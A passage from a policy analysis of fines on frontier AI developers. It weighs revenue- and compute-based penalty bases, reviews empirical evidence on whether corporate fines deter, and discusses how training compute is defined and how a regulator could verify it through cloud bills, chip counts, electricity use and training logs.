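### Last year's revenue, or none

A fine based on the previous year's turnover can be far too small for a developer that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the 2025 figure was about 12 times that of 2024. The table shows a 3% fine on each base and the expected fine at a 30% chance of detection.

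| Revenue used as the base | Amount | Fine of 3% | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $380 million | $11 million | $3 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $138 million | $41 million |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $997 million | $299 million |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $67.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $610 million |

If Anthropic had been able to gain $300 million by breaking a rule in late 2026, a fine based on its 2025 revenue would have been far too low to deter it. A fine based on its rate of sales at the time would have been about 15 times as large, which is more than enough. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million would have raised the limit only if the fine had been based on 2024 revenue.

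A slow investigation can reduce this problem if the law uses turnover in the year before the decision, as the GDPR does. If the European Commission applies the AI Act this way, a decision in 2027 would use Anthropic's 2026 revenue, and the maximum fine would be at least seven times as high as for a decision in 2026. A developer that expected to grow this fast would take the higher maximum into account. But if a company's sales were falling, a delay would lower the maximum.

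Profit would have been an even worse base for a fine in 2025. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

Some developers have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory led by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, had no product in July 2026. It had just received a large investment from the chipmaker Nvidia and said it could increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August the company had raised $7 billion and might have been about to unveil a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

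The EU's maximum fine for a developer without revenue is €15 million, or an expected €4.5 million if the chance of detection is 30%. The same developer would owe nothing under California's SB 53 if it had no wealthy affiliates. If it spent $500 million on a training run, a fine of 10% of compute cost would be $50 million, and one of 200% would be $1 billion. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors could pay either. The best argument for a compute-based fine is that such a developer has plenty of money to lose but no revenue from which to calculate a fine.

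### The case against very large fines

High fines can discourage useful work if regulators sometimes punish developers that have followed the rules. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of being wrongly fined for each large model it trains. A $1 billion fine would then add an average of $20 million to the cost of each model, or 4% if the compute costs $500 million. Some developers might respond by training fewer models or spending heavily on lawyers.

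Fining compliant companies by mistake also weakens deterrence, as Stigler points out, because a company that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Following the rules lowers the chance of a fine from 30% to 2% rather than to zero, so the break-even fine rises from $1 billion to about $1.07 billion. Clear rules would help more than a higher fine here, because a developer can be fairly sure whether it has filed a report, but not whether a court will consider its safety measures "reasonable".

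A fine can also prevent violations that would do more good than harm. If skipping tests to release a model early gained the developer $300 million and did $100 million of harm, a $1 billion fine would stop a release with a net benefit of $200 million. Stigler doubts that an offender's gains should count as benefits to society, and asks what evidence there is that society values the gains from crimes like arson. An early AI release is a harder case, since customers may benefit too. But the developer would be deciding for itself that the tests were unnecessary, before it could know how much harm they would prevent.

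Deterrence may also require a smaller fine than the formula suggests. A company worried about bankruptcy might avoid even a small chance of a fine that would ruin it, and a company that is caught may lose customers as well as money. Whether these effects make up for a low fine is an empirical question.

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution also bans excessive fines, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that this ban applies to the states. In United States v. Bajakajian (1998), a traveller failed to report that he was taking $357,144 out of the country. The Court ruled that the government could not confiscate all of it, because he had obtained the money lawfully and the penalty was grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence. A developer that owed hundreds of millions of dollars for an incorrect compute filing could make a similar argument. But the Court left open in 1989 whether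 the ban protects companies, and legislators usually have a lot of freedom to decide how serious an offence is.

EU law requires penalties to be both proportionate and dissuasive. These aims can conflict when detection is unlikely, because a fine then has to be several times the gain from the violation to deter companies, and its size reflects the low chance of being caught as well as the violation itself.

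The $1 billion fine in the example is about 3.3 times the developer's gain. That multiple is not unusual, since US customs law allows up to four times the lost duty for gross negligence and the False Claims Act allows three times the government's loss. The same 200% rate would be much harder to justify for a developer that spent $500 million on compute but saved only $5 million by breaking a minor rule. Its fine would be 200 times its gain, unless the court could impose less than the maximum.

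## Do fines on companies deter in practice?

Fines change how companies behave in some settings, sometimes even when the fines are small. The best evidence comes from polluting factories and European cartels. There is no comparable evidence for AI developers, because regulators don't seem to have fined any under the new AI laws. The formula in the previous section assumes that a company considers only the expected fine and its gain from breaking the rules. The research suggests that companies often comply even when the expected fine is smaller than the gain, but mostly in cases where the gain was probably small.

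### Small fines at paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the researchers could see violations that nobody had punished. Regulators in 23 jurisdictions recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

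In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two thirds across the state. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined one, though the effect on them fell from 64% in the first year to 27% in the second. Shimshack and Ward conclude that managers learn from a neighbour's fine that the regulator is willing to punish. Formal orders and notices that cost the mill nothing had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did less than an extra fine.

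The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%. If the same relationship held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7%, and under-reporting that cut a company's fine by 30% would increase them by only about 4%. That would make an uncertain penalty base less of a problem than the formula implies. But the fines in the data ranged from $500 to $600,000, so they are weak evidence about fines of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

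The 24 fines come to only about $2,700 per recorded violation, yet in an average month just over 2% of mills broke their limits. Perhaps exceeding the limits saved a mill very little money. Managers may also have worried about bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator, both of which Shimshack and Ward mention. An AI developer might have the same worries, but a gain of $300 million from an early release would probably outweigh them more easily than a small saving on water treatment would.

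The two-thirds figure calls for caution because it is based on 24 fines in eight jurisdictions, and regulators did not impose them at random times. If they tended to act after an unusually bad year, violations would probably have fallen even without the fines. Shimshack and Ward adjust for each mill's average record and for bad spells of up to three months, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

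The mills also measured their own pollution. Reported violations were no more common when an inspector was present, which suggests that most mills reported honestly, although a mill could have cleaned up for the visit. This comparison is weaker evidence than the repeated measurements in Gujarat. Shimshack and Ward think the mills had strong reasons to report truthfully, because employees who deliberately filed false figures risked jail. California's legislators removed a similar threat, the penalty of perjury, from Senate Bill 1047.

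Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Shimshack and Ward also cite work by Sarah Stafford, who found that hazardous waste violations fell after the government raised the maximum penalty. So the maximum can affect compliance even if regulators rarely impose it, presumably because companies don't know how close to it their fine will be.

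### Higher fines for repeat offenders

The US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat violators of its air pollution rules much more harshly than first-time violators. They face higher fines, and the agency can designate them "high priority violators". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this escalation achieves. They built a model in which each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, and fitted it to data on 107,705 plants, the sample size given by Figueiredo, in *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?*

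They then used the model to predict what would happen if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage at its current level, the agency would have to increase fines by 519%. Escalation works in the model because plants invest in cleaner equipment to avoid harsher treatment as repeat offenders, so the threat can change their behaviour without the agency collecting much money.

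These are predictions from a model, since the agency never ended escalation. But they support tripling the maximum fine after a first violation, as both compute-based bills did. However, an AI developer releases only a few large models, and the state has to catch it once before the higher rate applies, which is too late if the first violation leads to a disaster.

### When penalties fail

A broader review of the research is less encouraging about punishment alone. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies found in searches up to the summer of 2012. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies and sorted them into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Of the approaches used alone, only regulatory policy had a statistically significant deterrent effect. In a plain-language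 summary, Simon Goudie calls the effect of regulatory intervention on offending by individuals small but consistent.

Fines may still have an effect despite this result. A result can fail to reach statistical significance because there are too few studies or because they measure different things, and Schell-Busey and colleagues complain that researchers define "corporate crime" inconsistently. An average over many kinds of punishment could also hide a large effect like the one at the paper mills. Schell-Busey and colleagues' advice to regulators resembles criminologist John Braithwaite's "responsive regulation", which starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions if a company doesn't cooperate. This approach fits the evidence on repeat polluters fairly well.

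A fine can also make behaviour worse. The standard example is Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), *A Fine is a Price*, a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, the researchers introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall again when the fine ended. The researchers' explanation is that parents had previously felt they were imposing on the teachers, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

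The experiment tested one small fine, so a large one might have worked. The researchers also had only weekly averages for each centre, as they note in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which can't show how individual parents responded. When a French city later fined parents for lateness, late pick-ups fell, the opposite of the experiment's result. The city's fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude persistent offenders. It had also involved parents in designing the policy and explained the trouble that lateness caused for staff. Any of these differences could explain the different result.

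Companies may respond to fines differently from parents, and the paper mills improved after fairly small fines. Still, a developer with billions of dollars in revenue might come to see a $1 million fine as the price of not publishing a safety report, particularly if its managers had been complying mainly because they thought they should. The risk is greatest when paying the fine ends the matter, and lower when the regulator can keep fining the company or order it to comply.

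### Are EU cartel fines high enough?

Cartel fines are the best case for studying penalties that depend on a company's sales, but economists disagree about whether these fines are large enough to deter. Combe and Monnier (2011), in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, compared fines with illegal gains in 64 European Commission decisions from 1975 to 2009 and judged the fines to be moderate overall, whatever the chance of detection. Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013), in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?*, examined fines on 121 companies from 2005 to 2010 and estimated that roughly 30% to 80% were high enough to deter. By their account, only one of the 64 fines in the earlier study was high enough to do so.

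Most of the disagreement is about how to count years. In the earlier example of a five-year cartel, a 20% price increase brought the company about €16.7 million a year in extra profit, assuming customers bought as much as before. The table shows three ways to calculate the fine needed to deter the cartel if the chance of detection is 15% a year.

| Method | Calculation | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
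| Combe and Monnier, as Allain and colleagues describe it | five years' gain ÷ 15% | €556 million |
| Gain and detection both measured over five years | five years' gain ÷ 56% | €150 million |
| Allain and colleagues | one year's gain ÷ 15% | €111 million |

The Commission's uncapped fine of €120 million would be enough only under the last of the three methods, and the capped fine of €80 million would not be enough under any of them.

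Allain and colleagues assume that the members of a cartel decide each year whether to continue. One more year brings in €16.7 million and a 15% chance of a fine, so any fine above €111 million makes stopping more profitable. Put differently, a cartel with a 15% chance of detection each year lasts 6.7 years on average, so it earns €111 million in extra profit before it pays a single fine. Combe and Monnier divide five years of gains by the chance of detection in a single year, although the chance of being caught at some point in five years is 56%. Allain and colleagues seem to be right that this makes the required fine too high.

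Their own estimate is very sensitive to the other assumptions. In one set of calculations, with demand moderately responsive to price, 83% of fines deter if cartels raise prices by 5%, but only 33% do if cartels raise them by 30%. In most cases they also use the fine before reductions for cooperation, so many companies paid less than the amount tested. They concluded in the working paper that a majority of recent fines deter, but wrote only "a significant number of cases" in the abstract of the published version.

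Neither side has a reliable estimate of the probability of detection because, as VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing?* points out, nobody can count the cartels that were never found. The usual figure of about 15% a year comes from cartels that were eventually caught, so the true chance is probably lower. In another of Allain and colleagues' scenarios, using 10% instead of 15% cuts the share of fines that deter from 44% to 33%. A regulator setting a compute-based fine would have even less information, since it has no past cases.

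### What happened after the EU raised its fines

Comparing fines with gains can't show whether companies changed their behaviour. Haucap, Karacuka and Inke (2025), in *An Empirical Inquiry into Cartel Overcharges and Cartel Fines*, come closer by looking at cartel prices before and after the Commission adopted its current sales-based method in 2006. They compared EU cartels with cartels elsewhere, using 210 cases and adjusting for factors such as market concentration and the number of buyers.

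After 2006, the overcharge (the amount by which a cartel raises prices above the competitive level) rose by about 11 percentage points outside the EU and fell by about 10 points inside it. The 21-point difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04) and suggests that the deterrent effect outweighed any tendency of revenue-based fines to push up cartel prices. A 2014 EU directive that made it easier for victims to claim damages had no significant effect on overcharges.

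This is probably the best evidence that fines linked to sales change conduct, but it has several weaknesses:

- The comparison assumes that EU cartels would otherwise have followed the same trend as cartels elsewhere.
- Haucap and colleagues date each cartel by when it ended, so one that set most of its prices before 2006 can count as a later case.
- The data cover only cartels that someone discovered, and the overcharges are estimates made with different methods.
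- The 2006 reform raised fines and changed how the Commission calculated them at the same time, so the results can't separate a higher fine from a better penalty base.

The last weakness matters most for compute-based fines. The study supports making serious violations more expensive, but it can't show whether a fine set as a percentage of compute cost would work better than a fixed fine of the same size.

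### Do investors punish violations too?

A fine could deter more than its size suggests if investors and customers also punish the company. Several large AI developers are publicly traded, including Google, Meta, MiniMax and Z.ai. If news of a safety violation cut a developer's market value by billions of dollars, even a small fine might be enough to deter it.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, measured how companies' share prices moved when the press first reported a violation. They collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and found documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Share prices fell significantly, but the loss was about the same size as the legal penalties, so investors seem to have subtracted the expected legal cost and little else. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational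 penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, confirmed the result, and found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent data.

For accounting fraud, by contrast, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimate in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* that the loss of reputation is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. A likely reason for the difference is that fraud harms investors and makes customers and suppliers less willing to deal with the company, while pollution mostly harms people who don't do business with the company.

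Investors might react to a skipped safety test much as they do to pollution if the main danger is to the public, as with an attack on a water system. But if the developer misled its business customers about how safe the model was, those customers might leave. A false compute report to a regulator is probably closer to pollution, unless investors also start to doubt the company's financial accounts.

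Even a reaction as strong as the one to fraud would not deter the violation in the previous section's main example. The fine there was $50 million, or 10% of compute cost. A reputational loss of 7.5 times the fine would bring the total loss to $425 million. At a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss would be $128 million, less than the $300 million gain. With a $1 million fine, the same multiple would add only $7.5 million.

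A loss of reputation may also replace some of a fine's effect. Haucap and colleagues describe a study by Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Majied of 339 listed companies that the Commission prosecuted for cartels. Fines had less effect on the behaviour of companies that suffered a larger reputational penalty from the market, and most on those that suffered none. If investors mostly ignore AI safety violations, more of the deterrence has to come from the law.

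The size of the legal penalty therefore matters, but it has not always reflected the size of the company. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution research, found that legal penalties were hard to predict and had no significant relationship to firm size. A fine tied to revenue or compute cost would at least make the maximum more predictable and scale it to the developer or its model.

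### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The results from the paper mills probably apply best to routine duties such as filing reports on time. Developers must meet these duties repeatedly and gain little by missing a deadline, and a regulator can easily check that they have met them. A modest fine on one developer might well make the others more punctual, because there are so few large developers that all of them would hear about it. But if the effect fades as quickly as it did among the mills, a regulator that imposes one fine every five years will have little influence for most of that time.

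The evidence that fines deter is much weaker for a decision like skipping two months of safety testing, because none of these studies measures what happens when a company could gain hundreds of millions of dollars by reaching the market first. Allain and colleagues' calculations suggest that even after decades of enforcement, many large cartel fines are smaller than the cartel's gain, and cartels continue to form. So there is little reason to expect a $20 million or $50 million fine to stop a violation worth $300 million to the company, unless its managers also care about their reputation, their relationship with the government or the harm the violation could cause.

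It would also be hard to tell whether a fine on AI developers was working. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of a serious violation every year, and a new fine cuts that to 2.5%. Over ten years, we would expect about five violations without the fine and two or three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disasters would be rarer still. Shimshack and Ward could detect an effect because they had almost 33,000 monthly readings.

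Regulators could learn more by recording conduct that happens often, such as late reports, shortened tests and corrections to earlier filings. They would need to start before the first fine to have a baseline for comparison.

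## What counts as training compute, and can a regulator check it?

To calculate a compute-based fine, a regulator needs one figure for a model's training compute, but reasonable counting rules can produce very different figures for the same model. The biggest difference comes from whether experiments are counted. At three companies with available estimates, the training runs behind released models made up only about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending. Once the regulator has decided what to count, it must check the developer's figure. Cloud bills and chip counts can confirm a company's total compute fairly well, but they don't show how much went into one model.

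### Rules written for thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set out its preferred counting rules in a 2024 *Issue Brief*. The European Commission issued more detailed guidelines in July 2025 to help developers work out whether a model crosses the AI Act's thresholds. Erben and colleagues recommend slightly different rules. In 2025, Casper, Bailey and Schreier proposed seven accounting principles intended to close loopholes without discouraging developers from making their models safer.

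The Commission may have revised its guidelines since then. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports 2026 guidelines on general-purpose models, dated April 28 in one place and July 18 in another, but doesn't mention any change to the counting rules.

The table compares how three of these sources treat the main disputed items. Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the model based on its performance. In distillation, one model, the teacher, produces outputs that are used to train another, the student.

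| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned versions and experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Count, unless the data are public | Leave out if other developers could reuse the data |
| Attempts during reinforcement learning | No rule | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher | No rule | Leave out | Leave out |
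| Running a teacher | No rule | Count, unless its outputs are public | Count if its outputs are specific to the student |
| Safety tests | No rule | Leave out | Leave out |
| Safety training | No exemption | Count | Count |

These rules suit a threshold better than a fine. For example, the Forum and the Commission both leave out recomputation, or repeating calculations to avoid storing their results in memory. Recomputation doesn't make a model more capable, so it shouldn't push the model over a threshold. But the developer still pays for the chips while they repeat the calculations. A law that multiplied chip-hours by a market price would include recomputation unless someone subtracted it.

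### Experiments and failed runs

The Forum leaves out abandoned versions because the final model doesn't explicitly contain any information from them. The Commission's guidelines exclude compute that improved a model only through lessons people learned, such as compute used for exploratory research into better training techniques. Erben and colleagues treat experiments as a contribution to the whole field, much like published research that a developer builds on.

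That reasoning works if the figure is meant to indicate how capable a model is. It is weaker if the figure is meant to measure the resources behind the model, because the developer probably couldn't have trained it without the experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learns what worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. California's June 2024 draft, which based fines on all development costs except labour, came closer to measuring resources than the final bill did.

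Crashes during the final run are harder to classify. Crashes and other interruptions added about a quarter to the chip-hours in the main stage of training Olmo 3. A count of useful operations would mostly leave that time out, but a cloud provider would have charged for it.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose a developer generates ten tokens for each one it keeps, using a model the same size as the one it is training. For each token kept, it uses about 20 operations per parameter on generation (two per token generated) and six on training. The Commission's total would be more than four times the total for training alone.

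Erben and colleagues would usually leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, because other developers could train on the same data and it is hard to tell which model produced a given text. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. A developer that bought the data through another company's online service knows what it paid but not how many operations the service performed.

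The guidelines exclude compute used for failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A developer that generates a billion samples and keeps 1% of them counts the compute for all of them, but it counts none if it discards the whole set as useless. A regulator would therefore have to find out what happened to the data as well as how long the chips ran.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because a model's attempts at a task can take far more computing than the adjustments that follow. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that each move it played in training took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and that learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the adjustments would have captured about 0.2% of the total. The Commission's rule on synthetic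 data appears to cover such attempts, but its guidelines leave out the training of separate models that score them.

When the EU drafted the AI Act, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, so it hardly mattered how later stages were counted. It matters more now, and outsiders find the compute used in those stages hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute after the initial stage. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's own training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. That is about 5% of the total, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

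Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at a lower share of their peak speed during this stage than during initial training. If chips achieve 10% of peak instead of 25%, the same number of operations takes two and a half times as many chip-hours. A regulator that converted operations into dollars at one standard rate would therefore underestimate the cost of a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

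### Distillation

A student model can acquire abilities that were expensive to develop in its teacher, but the Commission's guidelines leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. Suppose a developer spends $500 million training a teacher and $20 million training a student on its outputs. If fines were capped at 10% of training cost, the maximum fine for a violation involving the student would be $2 million. Counting the teacher's training too would raise the maximum to $52 million.

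Leaving out the teacher's compute is a serious gap if the compute figure is meant to reflect what a model can do. But one teacher can train many students, so counting its compute could mean including it in several fines. Erben and colleagues also see no reliable way to work out how much of a student's ability comes from another model's compute.

The teacher model may belong to a different company. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models in a distillation campaign. MiniMax didn't pay to train Claude and presumably couldn't have reported what it cost. Including that cost in a fine would make the fine depend on another company's spending, but leaving it out would make the fine low compared with what MiniMax's models could do.

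New York's first RAISE Act draft avoided part of this problem by adding up the compute costs of all a developer's frontier models, including distilled ones. In the example above, each model would count once, so the total would be $520 million and the maximum first fine $26 million, whichever model was involved. This approach works only if the same developer trained both models.

### Fine-tuning and combined models

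Companies often fine-tune models that others have trained. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model cost $200 million to train, a company could spend $60 million on fine-tuning at the same cost per operation without becoming a provider. California's bill set its threshold at $10 million of fine-tuning spending, regardless of the original model's cost.

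Original developers also keep training their models after release. The AI Act describes training compute as compute used before deployment, which would leave out later updates. A law that based fines on compute would therefore need a cut-off date, such as the day of the violation. Otherwise, the compute figure could be out of date by the time the developer broke a rule.

The rules also differ on how to count computing for models built from other models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into one. The Commission's guidelines appear to require the sum, 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single amount, 10^25, because combining models usually adds less capability than the extra computing would suggest. The Forum would count all the computing if the developer trained the combined model further, but would treat models that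 only work side by side as separate.

### Safety work

The Commission's guidelines leave out safety tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They count safety training because it changes the model. Erben and colleagues support counting it, arguing that safety training is hard to separate from other training and can make a model more capable, so an exemption would weaken the definition.

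On the other hand, counting safety work could discourage it, a concern that Casper and colleagues' principles also address. This is a real possibility with a threshold, because extra safety training could push a model over it and bring new duties. With a fine, the effect would usually be small. Under a 10% rule, $10 million of extra safety training would raise the maximum fine by $1 million, and only for a developer that had broken the law.

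Some of this training is also very cheap. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of training on human-style preferences took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. At the same cost per operation, that round would add about $1,250 to a $100 million training run. Exempting work like this would save a developer almost nothing, while larger exemptions would lead to arguments about which training counts as safety work.

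### What DeepSeek's $6 million left out

DeepSeek (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It multiplied about 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states clearly in the technical report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments with the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of V3's final training, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model.

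The figure also leaves out R1, V3's teacher model, but the omission is minor. R1's own training took little compute, and its developers built it on V3's base version, so adding all the compute behind R1 would count the base version twice.

The missing experiments probably matter much more. If final training runs made up the same share of compute spending at DeepSeek as at MiniMax, the total would have been about $25 million. At OpenAI's share, it would have been about $58 million. DeepSeek may not resemble either company, but these estimates give an idea of the possible gap. A 10% fine would be about $560,000 on the published figure and $2.5 million to $5.8 million on the estimates.

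### Where OpenAI's $5 billion went

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of this, or about $480 million, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research. A fine of 10% of training compute spending would be about $48 million if the law counted only the final runs and about $500 million if it counted all research and development compute.

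The $5 billion comes from press reports on documents that investors received in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the end of the year. According to those reports, OpenAI had $3 billion in training costs and $1 billion in research costs. It was spreading the research costs over several years. Epoch AI assumed two, which puts the cost of the research done in 2024 at $2 billion. The conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption. The final runs' share would be 12% if OpenAI had recorded all of its research costs in one year, and 8% if it had spread them over three.

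OpenAI's $3 billion in "training" spending was about six times the estimated cost of the final training runs. If a law based penalties on training costs without defining them, the penalty base could therefore differ greatly depending on whether a court followed the company's accounts or counted only the final runs.

The cost of a single model is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The low values together give $130 million, and the high ones about $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but outsiders can't calculate a fine from this kind of evidence.

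These shares may have changed since 2024. According to a more recent Epoch AI analysis, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the compute it uses to serve customers. That is roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### Confirming one run and ruling out others

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks that need different evidence. The first is confirming that a developer accurately described the computing it declared. The second is establishing that it left nothing out, whether in data centres known to the regulator or in unknown ones. A fine based on one model's compute depends mostly on the first task, while a fine based on a developer's combined total depends on both.

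*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a checker confirms as much of it as possible, and the unconfirmed chip-hours set a limit on how much computing the register could have left out.

Suppose a data centre has 50,000 H100 chips, which provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. The developer declares 60 million for training a model and 40 million for serving customers. If the regulator can confirm both, 8 million are unexplained. At $2 an hour, those are worth $16 million, so a 10% fine could be at most $1.6 million too low. If the regulator can't tell whether the 40 million chip-hours went to serving customers, the uncertain amount rises to $96 million, and the fine could be up to $9.6 million too low.

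The same evidence would still be enough to check compliance with a threshold. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 80 million chip-hours even when H100s achieve 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, so 48 million chip-hours couldn't have supported a second, undeclared run of that size. Most research on verification deals with limits on large training runs, where the checker only has to rule out a violation.

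### Bills, chip counts and electricity

Cloud providers already have billing information and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that providers could probably use these to distinguish large-scale training from other work and to measure how much compute the training used. Providers could not confirm what data a model trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

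A cloud provider's bill should give the number of rented chip-hours almost exactly, but this is only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model. Erben and colleagues suggest that data on traffic between chips could narrow the estimate, though it would still be an upper limit. Bills would be most useful for checking companies like MiniMax, which uses only cloud services for its research and development. They are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as at Google.

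A regulator may also have trouble getting the records. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' help or have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to prove they have complied.

Chip inventories also give an upper limit, but it is usually very high. Meta announced in 2024 that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 35% of peak speed, that many chips could perform about 9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for nine runs at the threshold used in several laws. A regulator could infer from an inventory that Meta could have trained a very large model, but not whether it did.

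Inventories are more useful for finding developers that haven't reported anything, because only a few companies own enough chips for the largest training runs. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a model can be trained across several smaller sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the sites. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

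A regulator can roughly check the total using electricity use. The AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. Suppose a training run used 100 gigawatt-hours, and each chip needed between 1.2 and 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The run would have taken between 67 million and 83 million chip-hours, which would cost $133 million to $167 million at $2 per chip-hour. The range would be wider if the regulator didn't know which chips the developer had used.

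Power data are much weaker evidence of what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify work from power consumption alone, at least when a government is trying to evade the checks. It might be easier if inspectors could briefly examine the code and learn the pattern of power use for each kind of work.

### Training logs

The best existing evidence of how much compute went into a single model is the developer's own records. Erben and colleagues recommend asking developers for the number and type of chips, how busy the chips were throughout training, and the model's design. The regulator can then calculate the compute once from the hardware and once from the design, and compare the results.

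In 23 cases with both kinds of estimate, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the estimates are $100 million and $140 million, the geometric mean is about $118 million, and a 10% fine would be $11.8 million. The gap should be smaller with complete records, as it was for Olmo 3, where the two estimates were within 8% of each other.

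The comparison can expose careless errors, but the developer supplies the information for both estimates. Erben and colleagues also suggest treating a gap between them as evidence of a violation only if it is implausibly large, such as a factor of ten. An error of that size could reduce a $20 million fine to $2 million, so a regulator setting fines would have to investigate much smaller gaps.

Different kinds of work are also hard to separate in hardware logs. The logs cover everything the chips did, including tests, experiments and recomputation, and current tools can't measure utilisation separately when two programs share a chip. The more items a law excludes from training compute, the more a regulator has to rely on the developer's labels. A broad definition would be easier to check, even though it would include work that had little to do with the model.

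Models generally do better on standard tests when trained with more compute, so a score that is unusually high for the reported compute could prompt an investigation. But a distilled model may also score unusually well for its compute, so a high score wouldn't show that the developer underreported.

### Repeating part of the training

A checker can test a developer's records by repeating part of a training run. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The checker starts from one saved copy, carries out the declared steps, and compares the result with the next copy. If the records omit some of the training between the two copies, the result shouldn't match.

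Checking a random sample would cost much less than repeating the whole run. Suppose a $200 million run has 1,000 such intervals, and the records are wrong for 50 of them. Checking ten intervals would give about a 40% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 60 would give about 95%. Repeating those 60 would cost about $12 million, or 60% of a $20 million maximum fine. The method also covers only the steps that changed the model, not the experiments or the training of a teacher model.

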